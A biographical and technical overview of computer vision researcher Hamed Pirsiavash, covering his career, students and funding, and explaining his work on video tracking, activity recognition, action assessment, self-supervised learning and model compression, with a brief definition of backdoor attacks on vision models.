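# Hamed Pirsiavash's career and research in computer vision

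## Education, posts, students and collaborators

Hamed Pirsiavash is a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Davis. Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. His best-known work is on self-supervised learning, in which a neural network learns from images that nobody has labelled, and on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a flaw in a vision model that shows only when the attacker wants it to. He came to both fairly late, having worked mostly on recognising objects and human actions as a doctoral student and postdoc. Since about 2020 he has also worked extensively on making models smaller. The page *Hamed Pirsiavash* on the bibliography site CSAuthors counts at least 90 papers between 2005 and 2025.

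### Education and posts

Pirsiavash received his M.Sc. in electrical engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran in January 2006, according to an older version of his homepage. Two of his papers from those years deal with reading printed Persian and Arabic. This is harder for a program than reading printed English because the letters within a word join up, so the program cannot simply use gaps to separate them. Other papers deal with reconstructing magnetic resonance images from sparse measurements and with hiding watermarks in video.

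He then worked with Shahriar Negahdaripour and Hicham Sekkati on combining sonar and camera images. A camera records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled, while an imaging sonar records distance and the left-right angle but not the up-down angle. Once the researchers know the exact position and orientation of one device relative to the other, they can calculate the three-dimensional location of a point that appears in both images. Their paper won a best paper award at a 2007 workshop of CVPR, one of the field's main conferences, and a longer journal version followed in 2009.

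By 2009 he was publishing with his main adviser, Deva Ramanan, and his co-adviser, Ramesh Jain, at the University of California, Irvine. With Jain he worked on multimedia communication systems. With Ramanan and Charless Fowlkes he wrote a paper on bilinear classifiers, which arrange a classifier's weights in a table and build it by multiplying two much smaller tables, so there are fewer numbers to learn. His recent work on compressing language models uses the same method on a far larger scale. He and Ramanan then moved towards video, working on following people through a scene and recognising daily activities from a camera worn on the body. He received his doctorate in September 2012.

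From 2012 to 2015 he was a postdoc with Antonio Torralba at MIT. He often wrote papers there with Carl Vondrick, on subjects such as judging how well someone performs an action and predicting what will happen next in a video. In fall 2015 he joined the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) as an assistant professor, and he was an associate professor by the time he left. Nearly all of his work on self-supervised learning and backdoors dates from UMBC or later.

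Pirsiavash's group moved from UMBC to Davis in 2022, judging by two of his students' accounts. Nooralinejad, who began a doctorate with him at UMBC in 2021, writes that he "transferred with my advisor" to Davis in 2022. Abbasi Koohpayegani says his research post at UMBC ended in May 2022 and his doctoral studies at Davis began that August. Pirsiavash's own appointment may have begun somewhat earlier, since professors do not always change universities in the same month as their students.

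Pirsiavash is an associate professor at UC Davis, according to the computer science department's profile, *Hamed Pirsiavash*. The profile is undated, but AIFS, a Davis institute for artificial intelligence in food systems, gives the same rank on a page that also lists a 2025 paper. His work connected with the institute includes a 2023 benchmark of meal photographs for estimating what people eat.

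*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how reinforcement learning changes the weights of a language model, lists Pirsiavash under Meta AI and not Davis, without specifying the nature of the post. Two papers from spring 2026 list him at Davis again: *IO-SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to compress language models, and *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash, 2026), which tests language models that also take images as input.

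That test falls outside his two main lines of research. The researchers took three views of the same computer-rendered room, erased one object from the second view, and pasted in the same object as it looked from the third. The object is still in the right place, but its pose is impossible from the second camera position. A person or model sees the first view and the altered second view and has to name the object that does not fit. Across 615 such pairs, people were right 84.8% of the time. The best model, GPT-5, was right about 34% of the time, while guessing gives 7.9%. It did slightly worse when allowed to reason for longer. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may well be smaller now.

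### The ideas behind the research

A neural network for images takes in the brightness values of the pixels and, after many layers of arithmetic, outputs a list of numbers, typically a few hundred or a few thousand. This list is the image's representation, and the numbers are its features. An estate agent's listing similarly describes a flat by its floor area, number of rooms and distance to the station. Two flats with similar listings are probably similar, so a buyer can compare a hundred flats without visiting any of them. Training, rather than a person, determines what the network's numbers stand for.

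Researchers ordinarily train a vision network on photographs that people have labelled with what each one shows. The training program adjusts the network's weights whenever its prediction is wrong. The standard collection is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers with limited computing power often use ImageNet-100, a random subset of 100 of those categories.

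Pirsiavash called manual annotation "costly, ambiguous, and prone to errors" in the abstract of a talk he gave while at UMBC, which the CMU Robotics Institute's *VASC Seminar* page reproduces. Annotation can be ambiguous when, for example, a photograph of a desk shows a laptop, a mug and a sleeping cat, but the annotator may give only one label.

Self-supervised learning replaces answers supplied by people with a task made from the data itself. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the picture determines the right solution, so whoever cuts it up does not need to know what it shows. A simple task for photographs is to turn each one by a random quarter-turn and train the network to tell which way is up. The program that turns the photograph also supplies the correct answer. To answer correctly, the network has to learn something about heads, wheels and tree trunks. Researchers use the task to build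 this knowledge into the network's representation rather than to predict rotations.

That leaves the problem of judging whether a representation is any good, and the usual method is linear evaluation. The researcher freezes the trained network, so that its weights can no longer change, and trains only a very simple classifier on top of it, with some labelled images. If f is the list of features, the classifier gives category k the score

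w_k · f + b_k

which means: multiply each feature by a weight, add everything up, add a constant, and pick the category with the highest score. In terms of the flats, it is as if a newcomer to the city had to tell family homes from student lets by nothing more than weighting and adding the columns of the listing. A newcomer who does well at this mostly has the listing to thank. For ResNet-50, a common network that turns an image into 2,048 features, the classifier for ImageNet has about two million weights, against more than twenty million in the frozen part. Linear evaluation does use labels, so a claim that a network learned "without labels" is a claim about the representation and not about the final classifier.

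Fine-tuning is further training of a network, or of some of its layers, for a new task. For example, a hospital might take a network trained on everyday photographs and train it a little more on its own X-rays. This takes much less data and computing than training a network from scratch, which is why so many people build on networks that somebody else trained, but they also inherit any flaws in those networks.

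In knowledge distillation, one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% probability of being a wolf and 25% of being a husky, the student learns more than it would from the label "wolf" alone. The student can also copy the teacher's representation directly, in which case neither network needs labels. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, so distillation is one of the main ways to shrink a model.

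The last idea is the backdoor, which makes a model work normally on ordinary images but fail on images that contain a trigger. In Pirsiavash's work, the trigger is a small image patch. When it appears, the model assigns the image to the category the attacker chose, whatever the image shows. The attacker may plant the backdoor by slipping altered pictures, called poisoned images, into the training data. A good score on a standard test set is no evidence against a backdoor, because none of the test images contains the trigger.

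### Students and collaborators

Aniruddha Saha completed his doctorate with Pirsiavash at UMBC, with a dissertation on backdoor attacks on vision models and defences against them. They published papers together from 2020 to 2024. Saha then did a postdoc with Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland, College Park, where his subject was robust computer vision, according to the University of Maryland's *Current Students* page. Akshayvarun Subramanya, also a doctoral student, worked in the same area of the group's research. He and Saha were joint first authors of a 2020 paper about attacks on object detectors, and he was first author of the group's study of backdoors in vision transformers, published in final form in 2024.

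Ajinkya Tejankar began in self-supervised learning. His first paper with Pirsiavash, in 2019, used the rotation task to help a network cope with a new kind of image. He later worked on backdoors as well, and led the group's 2023 paper on defending self-supervised models. The *Ajinkya Tejankar* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists his 2024 doctoral thesis at Davis, *Improving and Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, and joint papers with Pirsiavash up to October of that year. The company Predibase lists him as a senior research engineer on its undated *Ajinkya Tejankar* page, and his articles there are about training coding agents and speeding up language models. The page still describes him as a doctoral candidate, so he seems to have taken the job before he finished his doctorate.

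Soroush Abbasi Koohpayegani studied computer science at Sharif, where Pirsiavash earned his master's degree, and worked as a vision engineer for a little over a year before joining the group at UMBC in August 2019. He and Tejankar shared first authorship on several of the group's papers on self-supervised learning, beginning with one on compressing representations in 2020. His later work tends to focus on making models smaller and reducing the computation they need. He interned at Microsoft in the summer of 2021 and at Apple in the summer of 2022.

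Saha, Tejankar and Abbasi Koohpayegani co-wrote a 2022 paper with Pirsiavash about backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning. The paper combines the group's two main subjects.

Among the later students, KL Navaneet has published with the group since 2021, first on self-supervised learning and then on compression. Parsa Nooralinejad, who moved to Davis, has worked mainly on compression and on continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks in sequence without forgetting old ones. He began an internship at Netflix in September 2025.

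Pirsiavash's longest-lasting collaboration outside his group is with Soheil Kolouri. Kolouri also studied at Sharif (B.Sc. 2010), then earned a doctorate in biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 and stayed for a year as a postdoc. According to his *CV*, he joined HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, in June 2016. There he led or co-led projects on lifelong learning, learning with fewer labels and attacks against AI systems, all close to Pirsiavash's interests. He was still at HRL in 2020, when he and Pirsiavash first published together, on detecting backdoors. He has been at Vanderbilt University since fall 2021 and is now an assistant professor of computer science, according to the university's *Soheil Kolouri* page. Their joint work has since shifted to continual learning and compression, and the language-model paper by Abbasi and colleagues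 came mostly from his laboratory.

### Funding

Public money paid for much of this research. The acknowledgements in Pirsiavash's papers list two US National Science Foundation awards (1845216 and 1920079), a US Air Force contract, and funding from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. The German software company SAP also contributed.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has funded two projects that Kolouri leads with Pirsiavash as a partner. The larger, worth $1 million according to Vanderbilt University's announcement *Vanderbilt engineer leads DARPA project to enable AI machines to gain, share*, is about lifelong learners that share what they learn with one another, as a fleet of self-driving cars might. The Vanderbilt and Davis team took on the algorithms and statistics, while partners in Britain and Texas worked on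 brain-inspired networks and hardware. The other project, funded by an $875,000 grant, is about uncertainty. Its aim, according to Vanderbilt University's article *Vanderbilt computer science professor leads DARPA project to improve machine learning*, is to find a fast way to calculate how much of the error present in any sensor reading carries through to a model's output.

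## Recognising and judging human actions in video

A robot that works alongside people has to understand what they are doing before it can respond sensibly. In *Visual understanding of human actions*, the abstract of a talk from his last months at MIT, Pirsiavash (2015) gave this as a reason for his research. The papers he wrote at Irvine and MIT cover how to determine where each person in a video is, what they are doing, when an action begins and ends, how well they perform it and what they will do next. They appeared between 2011 and 2015, so their accuracy figures do not show what computers can do now.

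### Following an unknown number of people

A pedestrian detector works on one frame at a time, drawing a box around everything that might be a person and giving each box a score. It does not link boxes from one frame to the next, so tracking has to join the boxes that belong to the same person. The number of people is not known in advance, and people walk in and out of view partway through.

Pirsiavash, Ramanan and Fowlkes (2011), in *Globally-Optimal Greedy Algorithms for Tracking a Variable Number of Objects*, treated this as a search for cheap routes. A route starts somewhere in the video, passes through boxes in later and later frames, and ends. Its cost is

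start cost + cost of each box + cost of each move + end cost

The cost of a box is minus its detector score, so high-scoring boxes lower a track's total cost. A track is worth adding only if that total is below zero. In the experiments, moving between overlapping boxes in consecutive frames had no cost, and starting and ending a track cost 10 each, so the scores of a track's boxes had to add up to more than 20. A false alarm that lasts for a single frame will usually fall short of that. No two tracks may share a box, and the best interpretation of the video is the set of tracks with the lowest total cost.

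A greedy method takes the lowest-cost route, removes its boxes, and repeats until no remaining route has a negative cost. But an early choice can spoil a later one. For example, the first route might start on one person and finish on another, leaving fragments of both that do not join up. The exact version of the algorithm therefore lets later routes undo parts of earlier ones. After choosing a route, it reverses every link on that route and gives the reversed link minus the original cost. A new route that runs backwards along a link deletes that link from the old track, so it can cut existing tracks and rejoin the pieces differently.

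If a new route can undo parts of earlier tracks, adding the route that lowers the total most to the best k tracks produces the best k + 1 tracks, by a known result about network flows. Each extra track lowers the total by no more than the one before it, so the program can stop at the first route that doesn't lower it. For K tracks in a video of N frames, the computation grows in proportion to KN log N, compared with N³ log² N for the previous method.

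The researchers also tried the simple version without refunds, which is even faster. It took half a second on a 999-frame street video filmed from a child's stroller, compared with 95 seconds for a commercial solver used in earlier research. It cannot guarantee the lowest cost, but it found pedestrians at least as well as the exact version. Pirsiavash and colleagues suspected that the exact version cut tracks too short. When they also deleted any remaining boxes that overlapped each new track, the simple version found 79.8% of pedestrians with 0.85 false alarms per frame. The best earlier method had found 75.2% with slightly more false alarms.

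"Globally optimal" in the title means that the method finds the lowest-cost set of tracks, which can still be wrong. Even when hand-drawn boxes replaced the detector and tracks could skip up to ten frames when one person hid another, 9.4% of boxes got the wrong identity. The cost of each track also ignores the other tracks, so two tracks can follow the same person. Deleting overlapping boxes is a workaround, but *On Pairwise Costs* (2015), a later tracking paper, criticises it for being unable to recover from poor early decisions.

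### Recognising daily activities from a chest camera

At the time, most datasets for recognising actions consisted of short clips, often of actors skipping or jumping on request. In *Detecting Activities of Daily Living in First-person Camera Views*, Pirsiavash and Ramanan (2012) wanted to capture ordinary behaviour in people's homes. They took a list of 18 activities, such as brushing teeth, making tea and doing laundry, from the medical literature on rehabilitation. Hospitals use such tasks to judge how well a patient is coping. Twenty people each wore a GoPro camera on the chest for about half an hour one morning and did everything on the list in their own apartment, with no instructions on how to do it.

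The footage ran to more than ten hours, or about a million frames. Ten part-time annotators then spent a month marking the activities, drawing boxes around 42 kinds of object and recording which objects the camera wearer was using.

A chest camera hardly shows the wearer's body, so the program has to infer the activity from the objects. An object in use is much stronger evidence than one that is merely in view, since a fridge stands in the kitchen whether or not anyone is cooking. Objects also often look different in use, with the fridge door open or a hand around the mug. Pirsiavash and Ramanan therefore trained separate detectors for "active" objects, meaning those the wearer is handling. These detectors also used position and size, because people tend to hold things close to the camera and near the middle of the view.

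Photographs from the web turned out to be poor training material for this. They tend to show a whole object from a flattering angle. A detector for taps that learned from ImageNet scored 0.1% average precision on the home videos, while one that learned from other people's home videos scored 40.4%. (Average precision is a score from 0 to 100% that rewards a detector for finding the right things and penalises false alarms.)

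Pirsiavash and Ramanan represent time with what they call a temporal pyramid. The program records each detector's highest score in every frame, then averages these scores over the whole clip, the first half and the second half. A simple classifier uses the three averages from every detector to choose an activity. In a clip of someone making tea, the kettle detector should score highly in the first half and the cup detector in the second. The halves are coarse enough that it does not matter exactly when the water boils.

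They tested the classifier only on people who were not in its training data. They also tested an idealised version that used the annotators' labels instead of the detectors' output, to measure how much imperfect detection reduced accuracy. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 5%.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy, separate clips | Accuracy, continuous video |
|---|---|---|
| Local patterns of movement, no objects | 22.8% | 15.6% |
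| Detected objects | 32.7% | 23.8% |
| Detected objects, including objects in use | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Perfectly known objects | 55.8% | 43.5% |
| Perfectly known objects and their use | 77.0% | 60.7% |

The gap between 40.6% and 77.0% shows that most of the difficulty lies in recognising the objects and how people use them, rather than in inferring activities from objects. When the classifier had perfect information about the objects and their use, timing hardly mattered in separate clips. It scored 76.8% even without splitting the clip into halves. The remaining errors are understandable. Washing dishes and drinking from the tap both involve a mug and a tap, and dental floss is so small that even the annotators missed some of it.

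In *Object-Centric Spatio-Temporal Pyramids for Egocentric Activity Recognition* (2013), McCandless and Grauman ran the published code and got 36.9% rather than the original 40.6%. They attributed the drop to changes in the dataset since its release. Their own method learned where to divide the video in space and time instead of always halving it, and reached 38.7%. It often confused making tea with making coffee, probably because the released detectors covered only five kinds of object in use, not including the kettle.

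Research on first-person video has since moved to large models that combine video with language, as the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes. *EgoOmniWorld* (2026) tests such models on sound as well. These models still make mistakes about timing and about how people interact with objects, according to *EgoCaptioner* (2026).

### A grammar for actions

The daily-activities classifier did much worse on continuous video, where it had to label each moment from the ten seconds around it. A recording of a weightlifting contest poses the same problem. It contains several lifts with long pauses between them, and the program has to determine how many lifts there are and where each begins and ends.

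Pirsiavash and Ramanan (2014), in *Parsing videos of actions with segmental grammars*, borrowed an idea from the study of language. Words make up phrases, and phrases make up sentences. In their grammar, sub-actions make up an action, and actions with background between them make up a video. In their weightlifting example, a snatch is a yank followed by a press, while a clean and jerk is a yank, a pause and a press. The rules for a video of snatches would be

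video → background

video → video + snatch + background

snatch → yank + press

Each sub-action may last any number of frames up to a limit. The score for a stretch of k frames combines how much the movement looks like that sub-action, how close k is to the sub-action's usual length, and how common the rule is. The program learns all three from videos in which people have marked the actions but not the sub-actions. It starts by cutting every action into equal parts and learning what each part looks like. It then uses what it has learned to move the cuts, and repeats the process. The resulting parts may not match stages a coach would name, though for the javelin they roughly matched the run-up, the release and the throw.

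This example of the scoring uses invented numbers. Five frames contain one snatch, and each frame gets one score for how much it looks like a yank and another for how much it looks like a press.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yank | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose a yank usually lasts two frames and a press three, and that each stretch's score drops by the square of the difference between its actual and usual lengths. The yank must come first, so only its end point has to be found.

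| Yank ends after frame | Yank score | Press score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 8 − 0 = 8 | **15** |
| 3 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 |

The best cut is after frame 2. On appearance alone, it would have been after frame 3, by 16 points to 15, so taking the usual lengths into account changed the answer.

Now suppose the video continues. The program stores the fact that the best snatch ending at frame 5 scores 15. If background follows, it adds the background's score to 15 and never needs to reconsider where the yank ended. In general, the best score for a video up to frame j that ends in state X is

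best(X, j) = the maximum of best(Y, j − k) + score of the last k frames

taken over every length k up to the limit L and every rule that leads from an earlier state Y to X. Each new frame therefore requires the same amount of work, at most L lengths times the number of rules, however long the video has been running. Twice as much video takes twice as long. The memory needed for the scores stays fixed too, because the program only refers back L frames, and it can give a provisional answer while the video is still playing.

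This works because the rules only add something at the end. More general grammars allow structures nested inside one another, like brackets within brackets. A standard parser for them must check every possible start, end and dividing point, so its running time grows with the cube of the video's length. In the researchers' test, the two parsers gave identical answers, but the general one took about 2.3 seconds per frame and theirs took 0.7 milliseconds.

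They collected almost five hours of YouTube video covering eight sports, with an average of six actions per video. The program labelled 62% of frames correctly. Finding whole actions was much harder. Average precision was 22% when a detected action had to overlap the real one by at least 40%, compared with 15% for the best earlier method. Precision fell to 8% without the preference for usual lengths. By sport, it ranged from 53% for weightlifting to 8% for tennis and diving. Loosening the overlap requirement to 10% raised the average to 43%, so the method was better at counting actions than at identifying when they started and ended.

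The paper attracted more press than any of Pirsiavash's earlier work. He lists coverage by NBC News, Wired UK and Technology Review, among others. In the MIT News article *Who did what?*, he suggested medical uses, such as checking physiotherapy exercises or noticing that an elderly patient had forgotten to take a pill. David Forsyth, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who was not an author, called the work "certainly the best of this sort that I've seen", but added that the problem was not completely solved.

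The tests were narrower than those uses require. The program was always told which sport the video showed and used a grammar for that sport alone, so it never had to tell a dive from a javelin throw. Each action also had a single fixed order of sub-actions. MIT News explained the idea with tea, where the teabag may go into the cup before or after the kettle goes on the stove, but the experiments did not test actions whose steps can change order.

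### Judging dives and skating routines

A physiotherapist wants to know how well a patient did an exercise, not just whether they did it. Earlier programs for judging movement relied on rules written by hand for one activity. In *Assessing the Quality of Actions*, Pirsiavash, Vondrick and Torralba (2014) set out to build a program that learned the standard from examples instead. They chose sport because the videos were free and professional judges had already scored every performance. They collected videos of 159 dives and 150 figure-skating routines from the Olympics and other international competitions.

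The program first estimates where the performer's joints are in each frame and measures their positions relative to the head, so that it does not matter where in the picture the person is. It then breaks each joint's path over time into slow and fast waves and keeps only the slow ones, since much of the fast movement comes from errors in locating the joints. The predicted score is a weighted sum

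S = Σ W(f, j) · Φ(f, j)

where Φ(f, j) is the strength of wave f in the movement of joint j, and W(f, j) is a weight learned from the judges' scores. The researchers trained on 100 performances, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the program ranks the performers in the same order as the judges and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For diving, the program scored 0.41. Non-experts who had read the Wikipedia page on diving scored 0.19, and an individual judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the panel's median. The judges had a slight advantage because they knew each dive's technical difficulty beforehand. For skating, the joint-based method scored 0.35, while a method that used raw patterns of movement in the pixels scored 0.45. Skirts and contorted poses often caused errors in the program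 that located the joints.

The program also uses the joint positions to give feedback. Because S depends on them, the program can calculate how much S would change if, for example, the left foot were slightly lower in a given frame. It then recommends the change that would raise the score most. For divers, the advice was usually about the hands and feet, and mostly concerned the jump from the board, the top of the dive and the moment before entering the water.

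To check the advice, the researchers asked MIT's diving coach to comment on 27 dives. They counted a suggestion as correct if it concerned the same half of the body as the coach's and came within a second of it. Average precision was 53%, against 27% for random suggestions. The test was forgiving, because a one-second margin covers much of a clip lasting about two and a half seconds, and a suggestion only had to identify the correct half of the body, not a specific correction such as pointing the toes.

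Pirsiavash and colleagues acknowledged that the model contains no physics, so a skater who followed some of its suggestions might fall. They also noted that it does not measure a diver's splash or directly check whether the diver's legs stay together, and that it handles only one performer at a time.

### Predicting what happens next

Judges had already scored the sports performances, but most video has no labels. Its frames are in order, however, so the video itself shows what follows any given frame. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2015) used this in *Anticipating the future by watching unlabeled video* to train a network on more than 600 hours of television shows and films from YouTube.

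Predicting every pixel of a future frame is very hard and mostly unnecessary. The network predicts the frame's representation instead. It takes in a single frame x at time t, and training adjusts it to reduce

‖g(x at time t) − φ(x one second later)‖²

where g is the network's prediction and φ is the representation that an existing image network computes from the real future frame. A classifier can then read an action off the predicted representation. The future is often open, as when two people lean towards each other and may either hug or kiss, so the network makes three predictions. During training, only the closest of the three counts for each example, which lets them specialise in different outcomes.

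The method learned what tends to happen next from unlabelled video, but other parts of it relied on labels. The image network that supplied φ had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, and the classifier needed labelled examples of the actions.

The researchers tested the network on television clips of people about to shake hands, high-five, hug or kiss. Given a single frame from one second before the action began, the network chose correctly 43.4% of the time. Guessing gives 25%, and the best of the simpler methods reached about 36%. Human volunteers averaged about 72%, and a majority vote among the 12 of them reached 85%, so the frame contained far more information than the network used.

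Vondrick and colleagues also used the chest-camera videos from 2012 to predict which objects would appear five seconds later. They trained the network on three quarters of the footage, without its labels, and tested it on the rest. Its average precision was 10.7%, compared with 8.2% for a method that recognised the type of room and guessed from that, and 1.2% for random guesses. The network did best on doors, taps and soap, and worst on television remotes, dishes and rubbish bins.

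## Learning without labels and making models smaller

The video-prediction network still relied partly on labels, and at UMBC Pirsiavash worked on removing the need for them. Some labels can only come from specialists. A hospital might have a million scans but only a handful of radiologists with time to label them.

By 2020 many researchers in self-supervised learning were using the same basic method. A program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping each one differently, blurring it or changing its colours. Training then adjusts the network until it gives both copies nearly the same representation. The alterations change almost every pixel, so the network has to rely on what they leave intact, such as the shape of a dog's head.

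A network could also pass this test by giving every image the same representation, which would be useless. Two popular methods, SimCLR and MoCo, prevent that by pushing the representations of different photographs apart, but this also pushes apart two photographs of dogs. BYOL, a 2020 method from DeepMind, trains an "online" network to match the output of a "target" network, whose weights are a running average of the online network's. In practice, this keeps the representations from becoming identical without pushing any apart.

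### Copying a large network

The recipe worked much better for large networks than for small ones. After SimCLR training, ResNet-50x4, a very wide network, reached 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet in linear evaluation, close to the 76.2% of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, reached only 45.7% with MoCo, compared with 56.5% with labels. In *CompRess* (2020), Abbasi Koohpayegani, Tejankar and Pirsiavash therefore trained small networks to copy large ones.

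Ordinary distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's category probabilities, but a teacher trained without labels has none. CompRess instead trains the student to recognize which images resemble one another.

The program keeps a pool of 128,000 training images, the "anchors". For each new image, it measures how similar the teacher's representation of that image is to its representation of every anchor. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features are identical apart from their overall scale. The program then turns the similarities into probabilities:

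p_j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

where s_j is the similarity to anchor j, and the "temperature" τ sets how strongly the closest anchors dominate. The same calculation with the student's representations gives another set of probabilities. Training adjusts the student, and never the teacher, to reduce

loss = Σ_j p_j(teacher) · log( p_j(teacher) / p_j(student) )

which is zero only when the two sets agree.

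Suppose the new image shows a cat and there are only three anchors. The similarities below are invented, but τ is 0.04, the value used in most of the experiments.

| Anchor | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat | 0.80 | 73% | 0.60 | 27% |
| Fox | 0.76 | 27% | 0.64 | 73% |
| Bus | 0.20 | about 0% | 0.10 | about 0% |

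The student has the cat and the fox in the wrong order, and the loss is

0.73 · log(0.73 / 0.27) + 0.27 · log(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ 0.46

Training therefore moves the student's representation of the image towards the other cat and away from the fox. Only the differences between the similarities affect the loss, so it would reach zero at 0.60, 0.56 and 0.00. At a temperature of 1, the teacher's probabilities would be 40%, 38% and 22%, and the student would have to match the image's similarity to a bus almost as closely as its similarity to a cat. In the experiments, students trained at that temperature did much worse.

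An AlexNet that copied ResNet-50x4 in this way scored 59.0% in linear evaluation, compared with 56.5% for an AlexNet trained with labels. Both the student and its teacher were trained without labels. The gap was wider, 50.7% against 41.4%, when the researchers skipped the linear classifier and gave each test image the label of the most similar training image. Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues knew of no earlier self-supervised AlexNet that had beaten its label-trained counterpart on ImageNet. An earlier method of Pirsiavash's, which trained the network to count visual elements, had reached 34.3% in 2017. The best version of CompRess follows a reviewer's suggestion and compares the student's representation with the teacher's anchors instead of the student's own.

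The result did not carry over to better networks:

| Network | Learned from labels | CompRess |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 71.9% |

The AlexNet comparison is also a little unfair, since only the self-supervised network had a large teacher. The researchers acknowledged that an AlexNet trained to copy a large supervised network would do much better than the standard one. CompRess was most useful when labels were scarce. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, a linear classifier on the CompRess ResNet-50 scored 59.7%, while a ResNet-50 that learned from those labels alone scored 25.4%. The group later used the method to repair backdoored models.

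### Learning from neighbours

CompRess needs a large network that is already trained. In *Mean Shift for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Abbasi Koohpayegani, Tejankar and Pirsiavash returned to training from scratch with a method called MSF. BYOL pulls together only the representations of two copies of the same photograph, while MSF also pulls together those of different photographs, such as photographs of two different dogs.

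The target network represents one altered copy, and the program adds the result to a memory of about a million recent representations. It then finds the five entries closest to that copy. The closest is always the copy itself, and the other four are its neighbours. Training moves v, the online network's representation of the other copy, towards all five:

loss = (1/5) · Σ ‖v − z_j‖²

where z_1 to z_5 are the five entries. With one entry instead of five, MSF is identical to BYOL.

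An untrained network finds poor neighbours. If it labels a photograph by its nearest neighbour, it is right only 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Bad neighbours do little harm at this stage because they still lie close to the altered copy and pull v in roughly the right direction. As the representation improves, more of the neighbours show the same kind of thing as the photograph. Training still requires two different copies. When the researchers fed the same copy to both networks, training collapsed during the first pass through the data.

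After 200 passes, a ResNet-50 trained with MSF scored 71.4% in linear evaluation, compared with 69.3% for BYOL in the same set-up. When the researchers altered the target network's copy of each image only lightly, MSF rose to 72.4% and BYOL to 69.5%. Lighter alterations made the neighbours more likely to belong to the right category. With a memory of 128,000 entries, the search for neighbours added less than 1% to the computation, and accuracy was still 72.1%.

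BYOL could still score higher with more training. Its original version reached 74.3% after 1,000 passes, each of which took about twice as much computation. Even 200 passes of BYOL took the group about a week on four graphics cards, so MSF's advantage was how well it performed with limited computation.

MSF also depended less on heavy alterations to the images. When both copies of an image were only cropped and sometimes mirrored, MSF scored 66.3%, while BYOL scored 60.1% with longer training. That could matter in medicine, where changing an image's colours might remove the sign of a disease.

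### Storing a network as a few numbers

The scores from 2020 and 2021 are now outdated, and self-supervised models have grown far larger than ResNet-50. DINOv2, from 2023, has over a billion weights. As models grew, the group looked for ways to reduce the storage and bandwidth they need.

Unlike distillation, which produces a smaller network, PRANC (Nooralinejad, Abbasi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the network at full size but describes it with far fewer numbers. It relies on a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same random-looking sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Anyone with the seed can recreate millions of numbers without storing them.

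PRANC uses the seed to generate k complete sets of random weights, R_1 to R_k, and builds the network's actual weights as

θ = α_1 R_1 + α_2 R_2 + … + α_k R_k

Training adjusts only the coefficients α. Suppose a network has four weights, and the seed produces the sets (1, −2, 0, 3) and (2, 1, −1, 0). With coefficients 0.5 and 2, the weights are (4.5, 1, −2, 1.5), so the two coefficients and the seed are enough to recover all four weights.

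The researchers' example is ResNet-20, a small network that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories. PRANC replaced its 269,722 weights with 10,000 coefficients. Another 2,752 numbers, which keep the scale of the signals steady between layers, cannot be compressed this way and have to be stored unchanged. With those included, the network became about 21 times smaller, and its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 81.5%.

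Just as two coefficients cannot produce every possible set of four weights, 10,000 cannot produce every possible ResNet-20. The method depends on large networks having very many good sets of weights, including some that the coefficients can produce, and it has to search for those directly. When the researchers instead trained a network normally and then looked for coefficients that approximated its weights, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 10.0%, the same as guessing.

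The group designed PRANC with slow connections in mind. Sending the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 over an underwater link at 100 bits per second would take more than 40 days. PRANC's version would take about 11 hours, but its accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 61.1% instead of 82.1%. PRANC also makes training slower, because the program has to regenerate all the random weights at every step, and it does not make the finished network faster.

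Abbasi Koohpayegani, Navaneet and colleagues (2023), in *NOLA*, applied the idea to fine-tuning. A company might want hundreds of versions of one language model, each for a different task. The usual solution is LoRA, a method from 2021 that leaves the original weights alone and stores only the change to them, as the product of two thin tables, A × B. NOLA builds each thin table out of random ones:

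change = (α_1 A_1 + … + α_k A_k) × (β_1 B_1 + … + β_k B_k)

For one table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights in LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta, the counts are:

| What to store | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The whole change | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA at its smallest (one column and one row) | 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 |
| NOLA with k = 128 | 128 + 128 = 256 |

The number of values NOLA trains does not depend on the size of the weight table. To adapt all 224 weight tables in the model's layers, the researchers trained 57,344 values with NOLA, compared with about 2.5 million for LoRA.

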